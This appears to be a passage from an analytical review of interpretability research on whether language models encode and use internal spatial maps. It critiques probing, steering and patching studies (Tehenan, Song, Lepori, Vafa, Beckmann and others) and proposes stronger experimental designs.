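| Score for the correct country, before conversion to probability | +0.01 | −9.25 |

The paper suggests that the gains were tiny because the model was already close to the best it could do. But edits away from the true location lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, so accuracy must have started at about 50%. The model failed to name the right country in about half of the cases, and edits toward the true location hardly ever corrected its answer.

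The large losses are hard to interpret because the two edits may have differed greatly in size. Suppose the probe's error is 1 unit, the probe uses squared error, and each step changes the error by 10%. After 80 steps towards the true location, the error is almost zero and the reading has moved by about 1 unit. After 80 steps away from it, the error is

$$1.1^{80} \approx 2{,}000$$

units. The 10% is only an illustration, but an edit towards a target slows down as it gets close, while an edit away from it has no natural stopping point. Chen and colleagues compared their edits with random noise in the classifier test, but describe no such comparison for next-word prediction. The fall in accuracy could therefore be general disruption. Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires and checking whether GPT-Neo itself said "Argentina" would have been a much better test.

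### One template and six relations

Tehenan and colleagues studied described objects instead of real places. They define a spatial world model as a linear representation of physical space and how objects are arranged in it. If a model has one, "above" and "below" should correspond to opposite directions in its activations, and directions should add up like steps on a map. This definition doesn't require the model to use the representation, so they tested whether it does separately, by steering.

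The descriptions used 61 objects, six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) and one sentence template, as in "The cup is above the table." Each sentence names two different objects, so there are $61 \times 60 \times 6 = 21{,}960$ possible sentences. The steering test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to follow instructions.

The range of objects helps to show that a probe hasn't just memorised particular pairs. But a more basic problem remains, because every sentence states its relation and a text-only baseline would also score perfectly. In Garg's terms, there is no headroom between that baseline and the best possible score, so even a perfect probe score is no evidence that the model computed the relation.

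### Opposites and sums

The geometry of the six directions is potentially better evidence, because a program that only detects words would not need to represent "above" as the opposite of "below". Tehenan and colleagues compared the directions in the original activations and again after reducing them to three principal components. The reduction tends to make such pairs look more opposite than they are, so the comparison in the original activations is the one to judge by. In that comparison, "in front" and "behind" were only weakly opposed.

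Some opposition would appear even if the model encoded no space at all. Suppose a least-squares probe with an intercept predicts six yes/no labels, exactly one of which is "yes" for each sentence. The labels always add up to 1, so their sum doesn't depend on the activations, and the six weight vectors add up to zero. If they have equal length and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between two of them, then

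$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k w_k\Big\|^2 = \|w\|^2\,(6 + 30\,\bar c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c = -0.2.$$

With a probe of this kind, a cosine of −0.2 between "above" and "below" would only match the average for any two relations. Only a clearly lower value would suggest that they are opposite ends of one axis.

The result for sums depends even more on the reduction. Tehenan and colleagues tested whether "above" and "right" combine by addition. The mean cosine was 0.40 in the original activations, which is an angle of about 66 degrees, and 0.99 after the reduction, or about 8 degrees. A value of 0.40 is far more than chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. But most of each vector must lie outside the three-dimensional subspace if the parts outside it are unrelated. Ignoring the average that the method subtracts, and letting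 $s$ be the share of each vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace,

$$0.40 = 0.99\,s, \qquad s \approx 0.40.$$

About 60% of the vector's squared length would then be unrelated to the neat geometry in the reduced space. Adding the whole vector to the model's activations also adds this unrelated part, which may cause the change in the answer.

Wording could also explain part of the 0.40. A sentence that puts one object above and to the right of another normally contains both direction words. If the activations held only a trace of each word, those traces would add up too.

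### What 446 successes out of 600 can show

In the steering test, Tehenan and colleagues added the vector for one direction at the last token and asked the model to name the direction. The edit produced the intended answer in 446 of 600 trials, or 74.3%.

| Direction of the added vector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
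| Behind | 5% |

The average is 100% for the two vertical directions, 89.5% for left and right, and 33.5% for the two depth directions, so the overall average of 74.3% doesn't describe any of them well. The edit for "behind" did worse than picking one of the six directions at random, which would be right 17% of the time. The edits produced "in front" fairly often but "behind" almost never, so they don't give the experimenter control of an object's position in depth.

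The number of trials also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. Three of the vectors succeeded in every trial, so the details of individual trials hardly mattered for them, and their 300 successes are closer to three observations than to 300. The evidence on whether the method works for directions in general comes from six vectors.

Even so, the vectors clearly had different effects. The paper reports no baseline with random directions, but the success rates rule out the simplest alternative, that the model answered in the same way whichever vector was added. The model gives only one answer per trial, so the six rates could then add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 446%. Three of the rates are 100%, and a default answer such as "above" could explain only one of them.

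A random baseline would still help interpret the lower rates. If random vectors of the same length made the model answer "in front" in half of the trials, the 62% for that direction would be much less impressive. The strength of the edit also matters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* concludes that the apparent emergence of concept steering in larger models was an artefact of the units and an arbitrary choice of strength. Success rates measured at a single strength are therefore hard to compare across directions or models.

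### How the edit could work without a position

The steering result shows that the added vectors can determine which direction word the model produces. To show that they change an object's position, it would have to rule out an explanation based only on words:

1. The description contains the word "above", and attention brings information about that word to the token where the probe reads the activations.
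2. The probe learns a vector that separates these activations from those for the other five words.
3. The experimenter adds the vector at the last token, where the model is about to choose a word.
4. The model chooses "above".

This sequence doesn't require the model to represent where the object is. The experiment would probably have high success rates whether the sequence were the whole explanation or the model encoded positions. Measuring the vector's direct contribution to the score for each direction word would help to separate these explanations, although at the last token even a genuine spatial relation may be hard to distinguish from the answer it leads to.

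Asking the reversed question with the same edit wouldn't settle this either. If the vector encodes the answer "right", the model will answer "right" both when asked about the cup relative to the book and when asked about the book relative to the cup. But a vector that encodes the relation "the object in question is to the right of the other one" would have the same effect, because the experimenter adds it at the last token without tying it to the cup. Inconsistent answers would therefore show that the edit didn't rearrange the scene, but not that Llama has no representation of the scene.

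The test also included no derived relations. Each scene had two objects and one stated relation, so the "configuration" was a single fact, and the scene contained nothing else that should change or stay the same.

Tehenan and colleagues' case is still stronger than one based on decoding alone. They predicted the geometry of a spatial representation, reported the original cosines alongside the reduced ones, which looked much better, and then changed the model's output. They also reported their low rates and tried to explain them. Their results support the claim that Llama 3.2 has directions for several spatial relations and that adding these directions can control a direct answer. They don't establish that the model computes its answers from an internal arrangement of objects.

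### Why "behind" may have failed

The paper attributes the poor results for depth to phrases that take more than one token. This could explain why "in front" did worse than "above", since the model has to produce "in" before "front". But it doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, had by far the lowest success rate, or why "left" succeeded every time even though it is usually part of a longer phrase, "to the left of".

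The weak opposition between "in front" and "behind" in the original activations may be a better explanation, though this is an inference from the published figures and not something that Tehenan and colleagues tested. Suppose later layers read depth from the first of two numbers, with positive values for "in front" and negative values for "behind". If the two vectors were $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, adding the second would lower the reading by 1. Now suppose they are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, which share more than they differ. Scaled to length 1, the vector for "behind" becomes

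$$\frac{(-1,\,2)}{\sqrt{5}} \approx (-0.45,\; 0.89),$$

so it lowers the reading by only 0.45. The rest of the edit goes into the part that both vectors share, which might stand for depth in general or for something unrelated to space.

This would weaken both depth edits equally, so it could produce 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind" only if the model was already biased towards "in front" before the edit. For example, if the reading started at +0.2, the weakened edits could move it to −0.25 for "behind" and +0.65 for "in front". If the model answers "behind" only when the reading is below −0.5, the "behind" edit would fail, while the "in front" edit might succeed.

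The wrong answers would help to test this. If the vector for "behind" mostly produced "in front", the shared part is a likely cause. If it mostly produced "above" or "below", the model may mix up depth and height, as Kang and colleagues found in a model that reads images. Another check is to subtract the average of the two depth vectors from each, rescale each to its original length and rerun the test. If the rate for "behind" rose sharply, the weak opposition would be the better explanation. If it didn't, the probe may never have found the direction the model uses for depth.

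### A repeat that would settle the question

Song and colleagues have come closest to the needed replication. Their descriptions gave the direction in which the objects were arranged and then listed the objects in that order. No sentence stated the relation between two particular objects, so the model had to derive it from the list. The researchers labelled each object by its place in the scene rather than in the sentence, and made their edits at the objects' names rather than at the last token.

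The flip rates of 46% to 65% in the text-only models are lower than Tehenan and colleagues' 74.3% but are much better evidence that the models use encoded positions. The experiment leaves open whether Llama 3.2 does too, because it tested no Llama 3.2 model, its edits covered only left, right, above and below, and it scored each edit on a single question.

A decisive repeat would combine Song and colleagues' kind of edit with the six questions about the cup, the book and the lamp:

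| | Tehenan and colleagues' test | The repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One stated relation, one template | Several objects, varied wording, some relations only implied |
| Place of the edit | Last token | The word "cup", after the model has read the scene |
| Questions | The direct one | All six |
| Comparison | Intended word | The model's answers and margins for the rewritten description |
| Controls | No random directions | Random vectors, shuffled labels and the other axes |

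The new experiment should first reproduce the original result with the same model, prompt and strength. If the six rates are about the same, the experimenter can be confident that later differences are due to the new design. The added controls would then show how much of the 79% and 62% depends on the direction of the vector.

Next, the experimenter should find the spatial axis using scenes with other objects. "The vase is left of the bowl" and "The bowl is right of the vase" put the vase in the same place, so averaging over both wordings removes most of the link between the position and the direction word. The experimenter should also use these scenes to choose the layer, and use the natural strength of 1.

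In "The red cup is left of the book. The book is left of the lamp," the model reads "cup" before it reads anything about where the cup is, so there is no position to edit at that word yet. Editing "cup" in the question avoids this problem, but the question about the leftmost object doesn't mention the cup. One solution is to end every description with a neutral list of the objects in random order, such as "The scene contains the lamp, the red cup and the book." The model has read every relation by then, so the same edit at "cup" can affect all six questions.

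The model may never store positions at the words in the list. To check, the experimenter can replace the entire activations at those words with the ones from the rewritten description, which should end with the same list. If the answers don't change, the experimenter has to make the edit at other tokens before a failure can count as evidence.

The six questions distinguish between the two main explanations, because an edit that only favours the word "right" never produces correct answers to all six questions about a scene. With 200 scenes, a 20% success rate on whole scenes would have a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. If the controls stayed near zero, wording alone would be an unlikely explanation for the successes, although the model would still fail in most scenes.

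The same test should then use a row of objects going away from a stated viewpoint, described with "in front" and "behind". The published edit failed on these relations, and success on left and right alone would not show whether the model represents three-dimensional space or just a few familiar axes. With a fourth object, such as a plate, the test can include a relation that neither the original nor the rewritten description states.

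The greatest practical risk is that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct can't answer the questions even without an edit. Llama-3-8B, a larger model from the same developer, failed nearly all of the relational questions in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. If the smaller model failed on nearly all of the rewritten descriptions, too few scenes would be left to test. Running the experiment on a larger Llama model could show whether that model uses encoded positions, but it wouldn't resolve the published claim about Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

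## Checking whether the model uses spatial information reliably

An edit gives the later layers a position that the model would otherwise have to work out from the text. It tests whether those layers can use a position, but not how often the model produces a good one. Suppose a model encodes the correct configuration in 70% of scenes, and its later layers use that configuration correctly 95% of the time. The model then reaches the right answer by this route in

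$$0.70 \times 0.95 \approx 0.67,$$

or about 67% of scenes, while an edit that supplies the configuration can succeed in 95%. Screening scenes for competence hides the difference, because the scenes that fail the screen will often be the ones where the model never encoded the configuration properly.

The successful results also come from particular questions in a particular prompt format. Song and colleagues used reversed pairs to check that a model is consistent about two objects, and the Othello edits changed whole sets of legal moves. Neither result shows that a model would use the same positions for a different task.

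### Good maps and poor predictions

Lepori and colleagues (February 2026) may have found what they call an "inert" representation, one that a model encodes but doesn't use. They tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion) on sequences of words placed on a hidden grid or line. Each sequence came from a random walk over a grid with 16 or 25 places, or from randomly chosen pairs of neighbours on a line.

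One of their measures of the internal map is the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the grid:

$$D = \mathrm{corr}\big(\|h_i - h_j\|,\; |x_i - x_j| + |y_i - y_j|\big).$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is word $i$'s position on the grid, and $h_i$ is its average activation over a stretch of 50 words. In a 4 by 4 grid, neighbouring words are one step apart and words in opposite corners are six steps apart, so a model with a good map should have much more similar activations for neighbours than for opposite corners.

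The maps were about equally good by these measures in both prompt formats, but the models predicted valid next words less reliably when the sequence was in the user's message than when they were continuing their own reply. There was still a difference with sequences of about 1,500 words.

The models may not use the map in either format. When a model continues its own reply, it can copy whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last word, but when formatting tokens come between the sequence and the prediction, it first has to find where the sequence stopped. Averaging activations over 50 words may also make the maps look more usable than they are, since the later layers read activations at individual tokens.

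Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are "largely inert", but they made no edits that could test this causally. A direct test would swap the encoded places of two words throughout the sequence and check, in both formats, whether the predicted next words change to match the swap.

### Learning a rule on the hidden grid

A harder task gave the models the random walk, then examples of a rule that maps each word to another, such as the word two rows further down. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. Because the words are arbitrary, knowing their usual meanings doesn't help.

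The open models did poorly, scoring about 40% at best, on the 4 by 4 grid with rules that move one or two rows down. Lepori and colleagues calculate that a model could score 33.3% on the one-row rule by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one in the walk.

The two-row rule also has a shortcut, which the paper doesn't discuss. The rule maps the eight words in the top two rows to the eight in the bottom two. If the prompt's six examples are all different, they use 12 of the 16 words. The new word is one of the remaining four, so a model that guesses among the other three is right a third of the time. Under either rule, then, the 40% accuracy is little better than what a model could get without a map.

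When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75% on the 4 by 4 grid. They could evidently learn the rule, so difficulty learning it wasn't the only obstacle. But this doesn't prove that the models had the map and ignored it, because the words formed a less accurate map when they appeared in the examples of the rule than when they appeared in the walk. The models may have failed partly because the map didn't reach the tokens where they needed it.

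Lepori and colleagues also tested four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some of them did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but a description could count as correct without placing any word on the grid. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their answers but didn't make them reliable.

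### Three tasks inside two models

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (March 2026) compares three kinds of spatial task. In the relational task, the model infers how two objects are related from statements about other pairs. In the orientation task, it works out which way someone is facing after a series of turns. In the program task, it starts at a point and follows instructions such as "Move right by 2 units" or instructions to reflect across an axis. Each question has four options, and the model answers with a single letter.

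The table gives the English results for the instruction-trained models, with the best probe scores for relative position, facing direction and final coordinates.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B probe $R^2$ | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Orientation | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Program | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

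The probes did equally well on the two models, although Llama answered almost nothing correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so Llama probably didn't answer with a letter in most cases. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it encodes positions without using them. The probe scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline that predicts the positions from the text alone.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports that spatial information peaks in the middle layers and declines sharply towards the end. I wouldn't rely on the exact layers. The paper's text puts Qwen's peak for the program task at layer 16, with an $R^2$ of about 0.25, while the table of results puts it at layer 20, with 0.40. The paper also reports a peak at layer 31 for the version of Qwen without instruction training, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. The paper treats the decline as a sign that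 spatial representations are fragile, but it could equally mean that the model no longer needs them, since the last layers only have to produce a letter.

The patching experiment changed one instruction in a program, such as "move left" to "move right", and copied activations from the changed program into the original run. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers. The minimal effect in the final layers is odd because replacing the last token's activation in the final layer would necessarily reproduce the other program's output. Either the patch didn't include that token or the researchers measured something other than the output. The paper doesn't specify which tokens were patched, and the figure it cites for this result plots changes in the activations instead of changes in the answers. The experiment supports some causal role for the middle layers, but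 it replaced whole activations, so it can't show whether position information caused the effect.

The removal experiment has a more serious problem. Removing the top spatial features reportedly cut accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%. Qwen's highest accuracy on those tasks was 28%, so the loss can't be in percentage points. If it is relative, 56 correct answers out of 200 would become about 40, or 20%. Guessing would give 25% with a standard error of

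$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 3.1$$

percentage points, so both scores are within two standard errors of chance. The probes found almost no information about orientation either. There was hardly any spatial ability to remove, and the 29% shouldn't count as evidence that the model uses a representation of direction.

The 14.5% loss on the program task is more credible. Accuracy started at 62%, so the loss would leave 47.5% if it is in percentage points or 53% if it is relative, both well above chance. But the experimenters chose the features by how much they contributed to the model's predictions, so removing them was likely to lower accuracy whether or not they encoded spatial information. A fair control would remove non-spatial features with equally large contributions, and the paper doesn't describe matching features by contribution.

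The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at the best layer for each task, and only 12% to 18% of the resulting features overlapped between tasks. If the features are a good guide to what the model computes, the model has separate representations for separate tasks instead of one shared map. However, two autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features, so some of the low overlap could come from the method. Training two autoencoders on the *same* task would show how much overlap to expect when the representation is shared.

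### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The Manhattan directions that Quanta Magazine described come from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained transformers from scratch on taxi routes through a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave the start, the destination and the turns between them, so the models could learn the map only by predicting turns. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal.

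That is a weaker result than it seems. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move whenever no column is full, which covers

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

of all possible boards. The program knows nothing about the board, and its ignorance only shows near the end of the game.

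Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same turns after both. If they lead to different intersections, some sequence of turns should be legal from only one, and the model should accept it only there. The models did badly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also failed to produce valid routes when forced to take detours, and Vafa said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* that he was surprised by how quickly performance deteriorated.

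These failures show that the model has not completely recovered the map in Vafa and colleagues' sense, which requires a model to accept exactly the sequences of turns that the streets allow. They don't show whether the model has an inaccurate map or an accurate one that it sometimes uses incorrectly.

### Wrong turns from a good map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the taxi model that had learned from random walks. At the best layer, they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also added the vector for one intersection to the model's activations, gave the model a turn to make, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, it was the correct next intersection, out of more than 4,500 intersections.

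Next they moved the taxi's encoded position to an intersection beside the destination and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. It did in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. But success in one scene is weak evidence. If there were ten scenes per intersection, an edit that made the model choose one of four turns at random would succeed at least once for 94% of intersections. The street test is better evidence because a random guess would almost never pick the right intersection.

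Yet the same model made illegal turns on 8.5% of long routes. Most of these errors came from the way it stores the map. The vectors for the intersections occupy a small part of the activation space and overlap, so when the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make the signal for another one stronger. The signal for the true intersection was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Strengthening this signal or removing the noise made illegal turns less likely.

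A map reconstructed from the model's routes overstates how common such errors are. If 8.5% of 1,000 routes contain an illegal turn, the map contains at least 85 errors, while the correct turns mostly retrace the same streets. Comparing two routes to the same intersection can mislead in a similar way. In all 146 such pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model had encoded the correct intersection after both routes. The 94 pairs that failed the test did so because the model made errors later, when it continued the routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* had already addressed this type of problem in 2025 by testing the model on trips that require planning no further ahead than the training data does, so that failures would be more likely to reflect flaws in the model's internal map.

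A model can use spatial information unreliably even when an edit to that information succeeds, as in the example at the start of this section. The edit inserts a clear position, but the model's own signal is sometimes too weak. Vafa and colleagues' behavioural results still stand under Beckmann and colleagues' analysis, because the model gives bad directions whatever the cause. The detailed account of the errors comes from the model trained on random walks, and MIT reports that training on random choices produced more accurate world models, so the same explanation may not hold for the models trained on shortest paths.

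### Using the map to learn something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tests whether a model uses a world model when it learns a new task. The researchers train the model briefly on a small artificial dataset, examine its predictions for new inputs, and repeat this with many datasets. If the model has learned the proposed world model, its predictions should depend on the state of the world and not on other features of the input. The paper calls this test an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of function a learning procedure tends to arrive at when several functions fit the data.

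An experimenter could give each configuration of a described scene an arbitrary number and train the model to give the numbers for a few descriptions. "The cup is left of the book" and "The book is right of the cup" describe the same configuration, so a model that uses the configuration should give both the same number, even if it was trained only on the first. A model that relies on wording might give the second the number of another description containing "right".

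If a model failed the probe, we could conclude that it doesn't readily generalise from configurations under that kind of training, but it might still use them to answer ordinary spatial questions. Training also changes the model's weights, so the probe measures what the model tends to learn, while an edit measures what it computes now. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

### Mazes in two formats

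Li and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether models can use the same maze in two text formats. The table shows the results for 50 mazes of five by five cells, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | List of connections, direct | List, step by step | Drawn in characters, direct | Drawn, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
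| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |

With step-by-step reasoning, three of the four models did far better with the list than with the other format. This is evidence against the idea that these models turn both formats into the same internal map and use it to solve the maze. They could still build a map only from lists, which would be a local world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe it.

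The test could make the drawn mazes look harder than they are. It counted an answer as correct only if it matched one particular path, although the mazes contained loops and often had several workable routes. Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's scores on drawn mazes also hardly changed with the prompt. On seven-by-seven mazes, both models scored between 14% and 16% with all three prompt styles that the researchers tried without examples. The test may partly explain why two different models had such similar scores. For instance, they may have been able to match the expected path only in mazes with an obvious route.

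Li and colleagues also asked models several questions about distances in the same maze to see whether they reused earlier results. When the last question in one series was identical to the first, Gemini repeated its whole search. This was inefficient, but it isn't evidence that the model lacked a map, because the maze was still in the text for it to search again.

In another series, the models mostly treated each question separately, which the researchers count as a failure to reuse information. But the first two questions gave the models little to reuse in the third. The first compares the distances from the top-left corner to the centre and to the top-right corner. The second compares the distances from the bottom-right corner to the centre and to the bottom-left corner. The third needs the distances from the top-right corner to the centre and to the bottom-left corner, neither of which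 appears in the first two questions.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence of limited range, because what the model learned from small mazes mostly didn't extend to larger ones. The researchers trained T5, an older language model, on five-by-five mazes. It solved 81% of new mazes of that size, but only 9% of nine-by-nine mazes. After training on nine-by-nine mazes, it solved 54% of those and 78% of the five-by-five ones.

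### Changing the viewpoint

Pan and colleagues' benchmark MentalMap (May 2026) contains descriptions of 100 simulated homes and questions at six levels, from facts about single objects to a complete list of the objects and their relations. Scores dropped most sharply on questions about viewpoint. Every model that answered more than 40% of the single-object questions correctly in a language scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions in that language. This pattern still held in 69 of 72 cases without the yes/no task that had let Qwen2.5-7B score well by default, so that task wasn't responsible for it.

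The larger models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed the same drop. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the highest average on viewpoint questions, at 29% across eight languages.

The models' scores often recovered on later levels. In English, Qwen3.5-Flash scored 14% on viewpoint questions, 65% on updating a scene after events, and 76% on listing the objects and their relations, where partly correct lists earn credit. The failure on viewpoint questions therefore rules out a world model that these models can consult from any viewpoint. They may still use a configuration from the viewpoint in the description, which an edit test with a fixed viewpoint examines. The higher scores on the other two tasks don't prove that they do, because a model can copy many of the listed relations, such as "the mug is in the cabinet", from the text.

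Pan and colleagues think the drop occurs because models, like people, struggle to hold a scene in memory from text alone. Their evidence is that people who took the test without notes scored 0% on viewpoint questions. I doubt the comparison supports that conclusion, because there were as few as three people per language and skipped questions counted as wrong. People also had to remember what they had read, while a model can attend to the whole description at any point, so similar scores could have different causes. But the human results show that failing these questions doesn't prove that someone has no mental model of a scene.

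### What written reasoning changes

A model that reasons in writing can record the arrangement of objects in its own text. In the cup example, it might write "From left to right: cup, book, lamp" before it answers. It can then use that sentence to predict later tokens, so it has less need to represent the whole arrangement in its activations. Success with written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of an internal world model. If the model fails when it must answer without written reasoning, that is also weak evidence against an internal world model, because the task may require more steps than the model can perform in a single pass through its layers.

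The effect of reasoning on accuracy varies a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 8% to 86% on the lists of connections but gained nothing on the drawn mazes. In Pan and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on English viewpoint questions from 10% to 43%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 percentage points. Some losses on other tasks came from formatting errors. When Mistral-7B had to list the objects in a strict format, the share of its answers with valid formatting fell from 70% to 7%. A lower score after reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse configuration.

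Lepori and colleagues instead limited the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse on the hidden grids and lines when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with no reasoning, especially at predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal map instead of faulty written notes. If so, a written configuration can keep a model from using a good internal one, but testing this would require access to the activations.

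Written reasoning also makes edits harder to interpret. Suppose the model has written the list with the cup on the left, and the experimenter then edits its internal representation at one later token to put the cup on the right. The old order is still in the text, so the model can read it again at every following token, which might undo the edit. The taxi model writes only turns, but it can correct itself in a similar way. Beckmann and colleagues found that it estimates its current position partly from the positions it encoded at several earlier tokens. This helps it recover when one of them is wrong, and would also tend to undo an edit at a single token.

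If an experimenter edits the model's internal state before it starts reasoning, the model may write out the new arrangement ("book, lamp, cup"), and its later answers can then follow that list without further editing. The list would be good evidence that the edit changed the represented scene, because steering the model towards the output word "right" wouldn't produce it. The later answers would add much less evidence, because the model could read them off the list. The experimenter should therefore score the list and the answers separately.

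The experimenter can test which source the model relies on by making the two sources disagree. One run would keep the original written list and edit the cup's position in the activations at every token that mentions the cup, including those in the list. Another would leave the activations alone and change the list to "book, lamp, cup". If the answers follow the changed list but not the edited activations, the model is probably using the written words, provided that the same edit works when there is no list. With step-by-step prompts, Wang and Xu found that an edit raised the intended answer's score but flipped no more answers than random vectors did, which suggests that the experimenter should also measure the margin between the answers' scores.

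With closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, outside researchers can only change the text, for example by rewriting the description, reversing the question or blocking a street. They can't read or edit the activations, so they can't tell whether a model has a map it doesn't use or has no map at all. The companies that run the models could do both. The scores here also go out of date quickly. They come from papers published between February and May 2026, mostly about models from 2025 or earlier, and none covers models released in the second half of 2026. A newer model might solve all of these mazes, but researchers would still need to examine its activations to learn whether it used an internal configuration, its written notes or better shortcuts.
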